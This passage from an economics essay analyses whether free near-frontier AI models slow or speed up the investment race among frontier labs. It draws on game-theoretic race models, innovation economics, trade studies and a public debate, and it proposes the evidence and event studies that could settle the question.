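This happens partly because no lab can get ahead, so research no longer improves its chance of winning and the contest part of the hurdle disappears. Each lab also starts to account for the whole danger. With three labs, extra research by one speeds up the shared frontier a third as much as if all three did it, and adds a third as much danger. The benefit and the danger shrink together, so the lab compares them as the whole industry would, which makes its hurdle r, or 0.25%.

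Labs at that hurdle put 0.06% of their computing power into research, take 69 months and run a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the contest disappeared but the labs kept separate frontiers, the hurdle would be 0.75%, and the labs would take 55 months and run a 12% chance of catastrophe. Research shares this small are hard to take seriously as forecasts, but they show how much of the racing in this model comes from the wish to get ahead.

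Releasing weights months later brings back part of the contest because, as Gan notes, the publishing lab has a head start for as long as the delay lasts. The lab also keeps its methods and failed experiments private, and Gan points out that research kept outside the shared frontier gives labs a private incentive to speed up again. The result also depends on every lab publishing, which the leading ones mostly don't do. OpenAI learns little from a free Chinese model about what Anthropic found last week, so each of them can still get ahead of the other.

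The last difference is that if American labs publish everything, foreign labs can use their findings without publishing anything in return. Gan leaves this out of the model, and says that publishing only among domestic labs would also need a limit on foreign access. The result therefore supports sharing research among all the leading labs at once, but gives little support to the claim that free near-frontier models calm the race.

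### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan chose most of the inputs for illustration and estimated none of them from data on real labs. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and picks the κ that makes them do so. Discounting and ignored danger account for only 0.75 points of the 8.3% hurdle, so the contest has to account for the rest. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large role is partly a result of how the inputs were chosen.

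The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab already takes full account of the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

For a smaller prize to calm the race, labs also have to believe the danger is large. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains between 20% and 69% of the gap, again depending on the order. Below about 12%, impatience and ignored danger push labs past the assumed 50% research share even if there is no prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, so the right number for the model is probably higher. But in this model, a lab whose leaders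 put the risk at 8% would race whether or not free AI models had shrunk the prize.

The model's biggest omission for this dispute is income from customers. Its labs serve customers with the computing power they don't use for research, but any income from this doesn't affect their choices. Free AI models reduce that income first. The labs' computing power also doubles every six months regardless of what they earn, so they never run short of money for chips. Adding customer income and letting it limit spending on chips would strengthen the claim that free models calm the race, because thin margins could then slow a lab that still wanted to race.

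Adding customer income would weaken the claim in another way. When a lab moves a chip from serving customers to research, it gives up the income from that chip. If free models push prices down, the lab gives up less, so research becomes more attractive. Gan's model can't show which effect is larger.

Finally, the modeled labs are identical, and each sets its research share once and keeps it, so none gives up after falling behind or slows down after building a comfortable lead. Real labs differ a good deal in money and computing power, so a free model might discourage one lab and spur on another.

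### Models in which firms can respond to each other

Three other papers from 2026 make different assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can stop only once and for good. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.)

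| Model | What firms compete for | Number of firms | What a free model could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Continuing profits, which rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's | Two | How fast profits grow with capability |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Continuing profits, including market share in one example | Two, though the upper limit on the race also holds for more | How much a lead shifts market share, and how fat margins are |
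| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A very large reward for being first | Varies | How many firms race, and what each can spend |

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's race models lets a firm copy the leader or a new firm enter, so free AI models can affect the race in them only by changing profits.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety work advances at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a rate β. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

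- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't settle into moving at the pace of safety work, because either would do better to race.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed is no longer stable, but pacing is.
- In between, either can happen, so two firms that would both prefer to go slowly can get stuck in a race.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. If free models reduced α to 1.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.75, and racing would no longer be stable at the same danger. This supports the claim, provided that free models reduce the percentage each improvement adds to profits.

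Free models may make the race more dangerous instead of calming it. In the earlier revenue model, an upgrade added $5 a day whether the free model was worth $10 or $13, so the incentive to upgrade stayed the same. But the upgrade doubled the company's income in the first case, from $5 to $10, and more than tripled it in the second, from $2 to $7. That difference matters in Fudenberg and Koh's models because the firm weighs the gain against the profits that a disaster would destroy. A company that earns $2 has less to lose than one that earns $5, so it will accept more danger for the same $5 gain.

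*Racing to Ruin* turns this comparison into a rule for stopping. A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profit from a little more capability exceeds the risk of disaster. In one example, two firms compete for shares of a market, and the size of the market cancels out, so doubling or halving it doesn't change when they stop.

How far the race can go depends on how strongly a lead shifts market share. At one set of values from the paper, the limit is 3.5 units of capability. Halving the effect of a lead reduces the limit to 2.5, and removing the effect reduces it to 1. Free models could calm this race by making customers less likely to switch for a slightly better product, but not by lowering everyone's prices.

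Another example in the paper supports the view that free models would speed up the race. Two firms sell the same good, and better technology lowers their costs. At the paper's values, if buyers will pay at most $5, the race goes no further than 0.59 units. At $3, the formula gives a limit of 1.10, nearly twice as far. Firms with high margins gain a smaller percentage from cutting costs, so they stop sooner. If free models reduce what buyers will pay, the remaining firms take more risk. But this example fits labs that compete to supply answers cheaply better than labs that compete to have the smartest model.

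All of this assumes that firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted harm to society. A lab's current profit may also be a poor guide to what it has to lose. A company that makes no profit this year but is valued at hundreds of billions of dollars has a lot to lose, as long as investors still expect it to earn a lot later.

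Free models could also make pacing harder if labs respond by keeping their best models private. Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the new model. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and at intermediate levels of danger a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can keep adjusting can also reward each other for slowing down, but only if each can see the other slow down.

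Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give free models less credit for calming the race, at least when they bring in more competitors. If more firms divide the same total resources, each spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety, which makes development faster and catastrophe more likely. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In such a crowded race, a smaller prize might not make any firm stop.

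The results on money are closer to the argument that thin margins leave labs unable to afford the race. In them, firms with fewer resources always take longer to reach AGI. But UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, giving each of them more to spend may improve safety, because they can work on safety and capability at the same time. If the frontier has only a handful of serious competitors, free models that reduce their income could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

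## Working out when thin margins raise frontier investment

Economists were asking how much a firm will spend on a better product when rivals can copy it long before anyone modeled AI disasters. Most of them now start by comparing what a firm earns with a lead to what it earns without one, which is the comparison behind the escape-competition effect.

### Why current profits matter

The comparison goes back to Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, who asked whether a monopolist or an outside inventor gains more from the same cost-cutting invention. The monopolist earns P before the invention and P′ after it, so it gains P′ − P. The outsider licenses the invention to an industry where competition has already driven profits to zero, and gains the whole of P′ if the invention cuts costs by enough. (If the saving is smaller, the outsider gains less than that, but still more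 than the monopolist.)

Suppose P is $30 million and P′ is $80 million. If the research costs $60 million, the outsider will pay for it and the monopolist won't. Economists call this the *replacement effect*, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old one.

Free models destroy the profits that make a leader comfortable, but Arrow's comparison doesn't show that this spurs investment, because it leaves out copying. His outsider can charge a royalty to everyone who uses the invention, whereas a lab earns nothing from a free model that matches its own. Arrow also accepted that a monopolist might have more reason to invent if it could keep more of the returns.

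Later economists put copying back into their models. In *quality ladder* models, an outsider who improves on the best existing product becomes a monopolist until someone else builds a better one. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2014), in *The Schumpeterian Model*, describe growth in which firms invest in the hope of such monopoly profits. An outsider who fails earns nothing, so anything that lowers the winner's profit or ends it sooner weakens the incentive to invest. Nothing offsets this rent-destruction effect for an outsider. This account fits a startup deciding whether to train its first frontier model better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic, which already have products to sell.

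Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, changed who does the innovating. Each industry has two established firms, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can lead. A firm that is level with its rival, or ahead of it, chooses its research effort as follows:

research effort = (value of being one step further on − value of the current position) / β

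Here β measures how expensive research is. If staying at its current level becomes less valuable to the firm, it does more research, even if advancing also becomes a little less valuable.

### What a free rival does to the gain

Suppose two labs have equally good models. Each earns $30 million a month while they stay level, and a lab that pulled ahead would earn $80 million. Then someone publishes a free model about as good as theirs.

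| Profit a month ($ million) | Standing still | Leading | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free rival | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Free rival, leader keeps most of its profit | 2 | 60 | 58 |
| Free rival, leader loses half its profit | 2 | 40 | 38 |

The free model makes the labs poorer in both cases. A lab that stands still loses $28 million, which adds $28 million to the gain from leading (the escape-competition effect). A leader loses $20 million in the first case and $40 million in the second, which reduces that gain (the rent-destruction effect). On balance, the gain from leading grows by $8 million in the first case, so investment rises, and shrinks by $12 million in the second, so investment falls.

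In the earlier revenue model, the two amounts fall equally, but they can fall unequally if customers leave. A lab whose model is no better than the free one may lose almost all its customers, while a lab with a clearly better model keeps those who need the extra capability. The leader loses more if few customers need it. A company that uses AI to summarize emails probably won't pay much for a model that can also do original mathematics.

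The escape-competition effect also has a limit. A lab that earns $2 million a month by standing still can lose only that $2 million, so if free models keep improving, nearly all further losses fall on the leader. If monthly earnings drop from $2 million to zero for standing still and from $60 million to $45 million for leading, the gain from leading falls from $58 million to $45 million. Free models could therefore raise investment at first and reduce it later, even if the labs' goals don't change.

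The fall in profits that pushes evenly matched labs to invest gives a lab that has already fallen behind a reason to give up, unless it expects to catch up and then pull ahead. Suppose that lab earns nothing now. Catching up with the other two would have brought it $30 million a month before the free model, but would bring only $2 million a month afterwards.

A strategic prize makes all these effects proportionally smaller. If a lab's leaders value being first at an extra $200 million a month for reasons unrelated to sales, the gain is $250 million a month before the free model and either $258 million or $238 million after it. The fall to $238 million is about 5%, compared with 24% without the strategic prize.

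### When the lead gets shorter

So far we have assumed that a lead lasts equally long with and without a free rival. Now suppose that without one, it lasts 12 months before the other lab catches up and profits return to what the leader would have earned by standing still. Leading is then worth 12 months × $50 million a month in extra profit, or $600 million, ignoring interest.

| What a lead is worth ($ million) | 12-month lead | 8-month lead |
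|---|---|---|
| No free rival | 600 | — |
| Free rival, leader keeps most of its profit | 696 | 464 |
| Free rival, leader loses half its profit | 456 | 304 |

If the free model also cuts the lead to eight months, leading is worth less than it was originally, even in the case where the monthly gain rose. The break-even lead is a little over ten months. Anyone who argues that free models make the leaders invest more therefore has to show that the monthly gain rises by a larger factor than the lead shrinks.

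However, a lab that loses its lead sooner can also try again sooner. Suppose each new model costs $400 million. Without a free rival, the lab trains one a year for a lead worth $600 million. With a free rival, the lead is worth $464 million, so the lab still makes a profit on each model and may now train one every eight months. Its spending would then rise from about $33 million a month to $50 million, assuming it can build a better model that quickly. But if each model costs $500 million, the lab would stop training new ones once a free rival cut the lead's value to $464 million. A shorter lead can therefore raise a lab's spending, but only while the lab expects its next model to earn more than it costs.

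Aghion and colleagues reached a similar result with more general assumptions. In a version where a firm can lead by only one step, a firm level with its rival discounts future profits at the interest rate plus the rate at which rivals copy. If interest is 5% a year and rivals take two years on average to copy a lead, the firm discounts its gains at 55% a year. If they take eight months, the rate is 155%.

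"Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation" finds that a little copying usually speeds up growth, except in markets where competition is already close to its maximum, and that very easy copying drives growth to zero. Copying helps by bringing firms level, because level firms do the most research and both push the technology forward. The exception weakens the case that free models speed up the race, because a free model usually brings copying and intense price competition together.

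Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, apply some of these ideas to AI companies. In their model, customers judge a lab's model against its rivals', so one lab's progress reduces the value of the others' models. Each lab must keep investing just to hold its position, which they call the Red Queen effect. But a lab's next model will lose value in the same way, so this pressure doesn't prove that the lab will invest more. Their result about demand better supports the view that it will. When AI gets cheaper, businesses build products that use much more of it, and the industry's revenue rises. If that happens in reality, a leader could keep most of its profit despite lower prices.

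Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, reconciles much of this literature by asking whether a firm with a better product can win profitable sales from its rivals, and whether it can keep the benefit once they try to copy it. Shapiro argues that competition encourages innovation because firms have a chance to win sales, but that this may hardly matter if copying is fast and effective. An AI lab can win customers quickly because many of them pay by usage and can switch, but it has difficulty keeping its advantage.

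### The inverted U

If competition encourages firms that are level with their rivals to innovate and discourages firms that are behind, its effect on an industry depends on how often firms are in each position. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) used this to explain why innovation might rise with competition up to a point and then fall. Economists call this pattern the inverted U, after its shape on a graph.

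Their model has two firms that are either level or one step apart. They measure competition by how little level firms earn. Level firms each earn half a leader's profit if they collude fully and nothing if they compete fully. The table shows the results of their formulas for a leader's profit of 0.5 and a copying rate of 0.3.

| Profit of a level firm, as a share of a leader's | Research rate of a level firm | Research rate of a firm behind | Time the firms spend level | Total innovation |
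|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 25% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

From the top row to the bottom, a level firm's research rate rises by almost 60%. A firm that is behind does less research because catching up brings it less profit, though it still has some incentive to draw level, since it could then take the lead. The firms also spend less of their time level. At the chosen values these changes nearly cancel out, so total innovation barely changes, with a slight peak in the middle. At other values, total innovation only rises or only falls.

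In the 2005 model, competition can raise research because it is assumed to lower the profits of level firms without affecting the leader's, which increases the gain from leading. In the earlier example, this would be like the free model cutting the profit from standing still from 30 to 2 while leaving the profit from leading at 80. The formulas treat the speed of copying separately, and faster copying makes level firms do less research. A free near-frontier model lowers level firms' profits, speeds up copying and probably cuts the leader's profit as well, so the inverted U can't be used to predict its effect.

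The model also leaves out investment by a firm that is already ahead. If a leader innovates, the firm behind automatically copies the leader's previous technology, so the leader gains nothing. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is less suited to AI, where the leading labs are among the biggest investors. In the earlier model from 2000, leaders can extend their lead and do keep investing. But more competition can eventually reduce the profit that a firm with a large lead makes from extending it further.

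Both models assume that firms maximize profit. Aghion and colleagues also describe an older theory in which managers mainly want to keep the company alive and keep their jobs. In that theory, more competition always makes managers work harder, because it brings bankruptcy closer. They resemble the lab that would rather hold back but pushes ahead to avoid going bankrupt. The theory gives the escape-competition view some support that doesn't depend on the gain from leading, as long as the lab can find the money.

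### Evidence from other industries

To test their theory, Aghion and colleagues studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted each company's patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin, after deducting the cost of capital, so thin margins count as strong competition.

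Patenting was highest at a competition score of about 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of about 5%. The typical industry had the same score. The fitted curve puts patenting roughly 36% lower at a margin of 10%, and 31% lower at a margin of 1%, than at the peak. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close, as the theory predicts. This is somewhat relevant to AI, since the leading labs are technologically close.

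Innovation also affects competition. A firm that invents something important may drive out its rivals, which would make it look as if weak competition had caused the invention. The economists therefore also used changes that governments had imposed, such as privatizations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and orders from the competition authority. The curve hardly changed. They found the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but they had data for far fewer companies, and the result was not statistically significant.

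These reforms mostly exposed companies to rivals that also had to cover their costs, and they left patent protection in place. The developer of a free AI model may never need to make money from the model itself, and it competes with products that others can imitate within months. The British evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that thin margins can accompany more innovation than for any claim about what happens when copying is easy.

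OpenAI can't be placed on the curve either. Its reported costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, which would give it a large negative margin and put it far beyond the most competitive industries in the study. But much of that cost was investment in future models, and a lab can make a large loss while charging customers far more than it costs to serve them.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets the profits. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants paid for research that could move their firm's technology up one step. The researchers increased competition by lowering what firms earned when their technology was level. Participants whose firms were level then invested significantly more, and those whose firms had fallen behind invested less. This is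 good evidence that people respond to the gain from leading and not only to how much they earn. The experiments can't show how much a free AI model reduces a leader's profits, because the researchers chose the payoffs.

China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 is a closer parallel to cheap AI, because manufacturers elsewhere suddenly faced much cheaper rivals. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, Bloom, Draca and van Reenen (2016) studied firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. They used the removal of import quotas on particular products to isolate the effect of Chinese competition, and found that the most exposed firms innovated more. In the working paper, they attributed about 15% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports, although the same imports reduced profits and prices.

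One explanation for why thin margins can raise investment in new products is "trapped factors", meaning workers and equipment that a firm can't easily move elsewhere. When cheap imports make the old product unprofitable, the firm gives up less by putting those workers on a new one. AI labs could similarly shift their chips to developing new models when free models make their existing ones unprofitable.

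Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in an important check of the patent result. They also objected to how Bloom and colleagues had dealt with the many firms that had no patents, by adding one to every firm's count. In textile industries exposed to China, average patents per firm fell from 0.72 in 2000 to 0.042 in 2005. In other textile industries, the average fell from 1.97 to 0.11. Both averages fell 94%, largely because patent offices had not yet processed the later applications. After adding one, the fall looks like 39% for the exposed firms and 63% for the others, so Chinese competition appears to have helped.

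When Campbell and Mau corrected the errors one at a time, the effect of Chinese imports on patents became statistically insignificant, and in the version they think the original economists had intended, it became negative. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) replied that the criticism concerned only one of their nine results. The others covered productivity, the use of information technology, and the growth of more advanced firms at the expense of less advanced ones. That is a fair defense of the broader claim that trade made European industry more advanced, but the patent result is still in doubt, and patents are the closest of these measures to new inventions.

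*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2016) found that Chinese competition reduced patenting in the United States. The effect may have been different in Europe, perhaps because European firms had better opportunities to move into more advanced products. But because the European patent result is in doubt, the trade studies support rent destruction more than escape from competition.

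Neither case matches AI closely. Many manufacturers could escape Chinese competition by making more sophisticated products. Bloom and colleagues found that imports from developed countries had no effect on innovation. Like the Chinese goods, a free near-frontier model competes on price, but it is also close in quality to what the leaders sell, which may make it harder to escape.

### What Ball, Lambert and Stout disagree about

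On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and that they "deter further AI capex". onusoz (2026), a social media user who disagreed, reproduced the post in full. Ball later narrowed the claim to say that labs invest less than they would without free models, though total spending could still rise.

Ball's claim is mainly about what a leader earns, but he also holds that labs make their money in the few months after a release. If paid rivals catch up within months anyway, a lab that stands still earns very little even without free models, so free models can't reduce those earnings much. Suppose that in the example standing still already earned 2, while leading earned 80. If a free model cuts the earnings from leading to 60, the gain from leading falls from 78 to 58. When standing still had earned 30 before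 the free model, the gain rose from 50 to 58.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how hard the paid labs were competing before the free models arrived. If they were competing hard, free models can do little more to reduce the profit of a lab that stops improving its models, and Ball is probably right about the direction of the effect. But if a paid rival is only weeks behind the leader, it will also have cut the leader's profit long before a free model catches up, so the free model's own effect would be small. That fits Ball's narrower claim better than his original one.

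In the same post, Ball guessed that the Trump administration would conclude its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models, which would benefit his employer, OpenAI. But a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to draw attention to the idea that free rivals reduce the return on its investments.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and formerly built open models at the research institute Ai2, agreed with Ball that free models slow investment. He gave two reasons, lower profits and lower valuations. Both concern a lab's ability to pay for the next model, while the rule about the gain from leading covers only its incentive to build one.

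The example shows that a lab can want to train a model more while being less able to pay for it. A lab that earns $30 million a month can save $360 million in a year towards a $400 million model, and must find another $40 million. If it earns $2 million a month, it can save $24 million and must find $376 million. It may want to train the model more than before, since the monthly gain has risen from $50 million to $58 million, but it now depends almost entirely on outside funding.

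Investors who believe in the gain should be willing to supply that money. Shapiro thinks a firm's ability to fund research out of its own profits matters much less now that capital markets are well developed. That weakens Lambert's point about reinvested profit and makes valuations matter more. When a lab raises $10 billion by selling new shares, the new investors own 10% of it if it is worth $100 billion afterwards, and 20% if it is worth $50 billion. At a lower valuation, the existing owners give up a larger share of the company to fund the same model, though they may still think it worthwhile.

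Lambert expects these effects to delay the most transformative models, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He considers the delay good for society and wants different policies from Ball, which makes their agreement more striking. He also argues that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. If he is right, free models will tend to keep leads short even when their developers have far less money.

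Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, rejects Ball's conclusion. Stout works on innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group often skeptical of regulation. He accepts that parts of the market for models are becoming commodities, but argues that this moves value elsewhere, as Linux did in software, and need not deter investment. In terms of the rule, he disputes how much a leader loses, since it could still earn money from lower costs, better distribution or products built on its model.

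The argument that thin margins raise investment holds up well for the AI industry as a whole, but less well for the frontier. If value moves to applications and data centers, companies will invest in those, and they can run free models in both. They have a reason to pay for a better frontier model only if owning it helps them sell their other products and services. Alphabet might be in that position because it can use its own models across products with billions of users. A lab that earns most of its money from selling access to models has less other income to make up for thin margins.

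Stout also argues that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. If customers still pay for the best models, Stout reasons, free ones pose little threat, and if they stop paying, the premium wasn't worth it. But Ball wrote "deter", which is weaker than "eliminate", and a model can be worth a great deal to customers without earning back its training cost. Suppose a lab spends $500 million to train a model that would give customers $2 billion of benefit over several years. If a free equivalent appears after eight months, when the lab has earned only $464 million, the lab loses money even though the model's value to customers is four times its cost.

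In reply, onusoz argued instead that nothing speeds up progress as much as the open sharing of knowledge. This claim concerns the cost of the next step, which Ball, Lambert and Stout mostly leave aside. Lambert quotes Moonshot as saying that changes in K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. He traces one of those changes to published research from 2024. If published methods cut the cost of that $500 million model to $400 million, a lead worth $464 million would justify building it after all. But the leading labs may already have equivalent methods, in which case publication would mainly help the labs behind them.

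## Fixing in advance what would count as evidence

Suppose companies spend $100 billion on data centers one year and $180 billion the next, and someone publishes a strong free model in between. If companies would have spent $200 billion in the second year without the free model, it deterred $20 billion of spending, even though total spending rose. If they would have spent only $160 billion, the model added $20 billion. If they would have spent $180 billion anyway, it made no difference. The spending figures are the same in all three cases, so settling the dispute requires an estimate of the *counterfactual*, which is what companies would have spent if nobody had published the model.

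Differences in growth rates also compound. If annual spending starts at $100 billion, after three years it reaches $583 billion at 80% growth a year and $800 billion if it doubles every year. Free models could therefore have deterred more than a quarter of annual spending by the third year, even though spending grew quickly throughout.

We can roughly estimate what companies would have spent without the free model by looking up what they planned to spend before its release. But plans change for many reasons, and shortages can hide a weaker incentive to invest. Suppose companies want $220 billion of data centers and suppliers can deliver only $180 billion. If a free model cuts what companies want to $190 billion, they still buy $180 billion.

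### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view expects in the year or two after a strong free release. Every entry is relative to what would have happened without the release, so "lower" spending may still be higher than the year before.

| What to watch | Free models calm the race | Free models intensify it | No difference, because the prize is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training budgets | Lower, because labs expect to earn back less | Higher, even as margins fall | Unchanged, if the lab can still find the money |
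| Total data-center spending | Lower, unless cheap AI creates enough new demand for computing | Higher | Higher or lower with customer demand |
| Lab valuations and fundraising | Valuations fall, and labs raise less | Valuations may fall, but labs seek more money for training | Valuations may fall, but governments and committed backers keep paying |
| Exits from frontier training | More, starting with trailing labs | Trailing labs may leave, but leaders stay | Few, except among labs that run out of money |
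| Length of the lead | Shorter, because the leader has less reason to extend it | Longer, if the extra spending works | Unchanged, though labs may hide it by keeping models private |
| Willingness to accept joint limits | Greater, because a lab loses less by waiting | Smaller, unless the limits also bind developers of free models | Depends on whether each side can check on the other |

In Gan's model, labs wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to move at the pace a common rule would set, because each would gain by speeding up again. A smaller prize reduces that gain but doesn't remove it, so even someone who thinks free models calm the race should expect labs to want joint limits enforced.

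A lab might also support limits to get rid of free rivals. If a rule bans open weights but lets closed labs go as fast as they like, a lab's support for it isn't evidence of whether the lab would slow down. Support is useful evidence only if the rule would limit the lab's own speed.

### Which observations tell the views apart

Rising total spending on data centers fits all three views if demand for computing is growing. Stout points out that companies often make one product cheap so that people buy more of another. Cheap models could increase sales of computing while labs spend less on the frontier. For example, a lab with $10 billion of computing power might use half of it for training. If the lab has $20 billion a year later and uses a fifth for training, its training budget has fallen from $5 billion to $4 billion. Training budgets, when labs disclose them, are therefore much better evidence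 than total spending.

If a trailing lab stops training frontier models because it can no longer earn enough, that fits the calming view. It also counts against the strategic view, provided the lab had the money to continue. It counts less against the view that free models intensify the race, because the theories that predict more investment by evenly matched labs also predict that labs far behind will give up. If a leading lab stopped, that would be much stronger evidence of calming. Chizhik (2026) reports in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* that Dean Ball sketched an extreme version of this, in which only governments pay for frontier models. Free models would then have ended the commercial race, but perhaps not the race between countries.

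The strongest evidence for the intensifying view would be a lab that raises its training budget while its margins fall, and gives free models as the reason. The reason matters because a lab that cares only about the strategic prize might also spend more as its margins fall. It would support the intensifying view if the lab said customers would leave for the free model unless its own was clearly better, but the strategic view if it said it had to be first to automate AI research. An internal budget memo from the week of the release would be better evidence than an interview a year later, when the company may be looking for investors. We would also need to know that free models caused the fall in margins, rather than a paid rival's price cuts.

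An ordinary business can have reasons not to change its training budget after a free release, so an unchanged budget wouldn't show that a lab is after the strategic prize. In the earlier revenue model, a better free model often leaves the gain from an upgrade unchanged. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) has a similar result for safety investment. In its model, businesses that could use a free model instead negotiate lower fees from their AI provider, but safety investment stays the same. That result assumes the free model behaves like the paid one. Evidence for the strategic view would have to be a lab doing something that a profit-seeking company wouldn't, such as continuing to fund a frontier model after it stops expecting to earn the money back.

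Valuations are better evidence about the size of the commercial prize than about racing. A fall in a lab's valuation after a free release is consistent with all three views. But if valuations didn't fall, that would be some evidence against the calming view, unless investors had expected the release or thought demand would grow enough to make up for lower margins.

A shorter lead is also ambiguous. Suppose the best model gains two points a month on some test and its closest rival is eight points behind, a lead of four months. If the rival catches up by four points, the lead falls to two months, although the leader hasn't slowed down. Anyone who uses a shorter lead as evidence of calming also has to show that the frontier is moving more slowly than it otherwise would.

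### Event studies around release dates

An *event study* compares how a price moved around some event with how it normally moves. Björkegren (2025) offers a template in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. He took 23 open and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025 and measured changes in bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Starting before the release allows for leaks. Releases came about every three weeks and each window lasted about six weeks, so many windows overlapped. He therefore estimated the effects of open and closed releases together. He also repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates to see how often chance alone would produce a similar pattern.

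Researchers could use the same method on the share prices of AI companies, but it would understate the effect of releases that investors expect. Suppose a lab would be worth $500 billion without a strong free rival and $450 billion with one, and investors think there is an 80% chance that the rival will appear. They will value the lab at about $460 billion. When the free model comes out, the lab's value will fall by only $10 billion, so an event study will miss $40 billion of the $50 billion effect.

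Kimi K3 may be an example of this. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary, noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, so an investor who had followed that trend could have expected a similar model. It also has several possible release dates. According to *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a newsletter article, Moonshot released the model in stealth two days before announcing it on July 16. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that customers could use it through Moonshot's service from the day of the announcement, but couldn't download the weights until July 27. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so some customers would have needed even longer to run it themselves. By contrast, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model on the day it announced it.

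A researcher who tries all these dates and reports the one with the largest effect will probably find an apparent effect even if the release had none. The choice of date should depend on the question. The announcement date is best for studying investors' expectations, while the date the weights were released is best for studying the prices that hosting companies charge.

Other news that breaks around the time of a release is an even bigger problem. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan involving OpenAI, that same week. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, says markets reacted to R1 mainly between January 24 and 27, after people had tested it. For Kimi K3 he used July 15 to 17, a period that included company earnings reports, a broader change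 in chip stock prices and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. His figures describe how prices changed, and he doesn't try to isolate the effect of either model.

R1 was free to download, but DeepSeek also reported that training it had cost very little. If a chipmaker's shares fall after such a release, investors may be reacting to the low training cost, which a closed model could also have had. Taboga notes that Kimi K3 came with no comparable claim about cost. That makes it a somewhat cleaner test of how investors react to another strong free rival.

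Developers also choose when to release, often with their rivals' releases in mind. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a cluster of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, followed closely by new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the developer of a free model waits until a closed lab has just released a better one, investors may be reacting to the closed model. Björkegren's method can show cause and effect only if release dates are unrelated to other things that move the market.

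Even a perfect event study of share prices would show only what investors believe. Training budgets change over months, and labs prepare models long before releasing them. *Moonshot's Red Queen* says that Anthropic finished the main stage of training for Mythos in February 2026 but didn't release Fable 5, its public model of that class, until June. If a lab releases a model a week after a strong free one, the free model may have hurried the release but can't have caused the training.

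### Comparing firms that sell models with firms that sell computing

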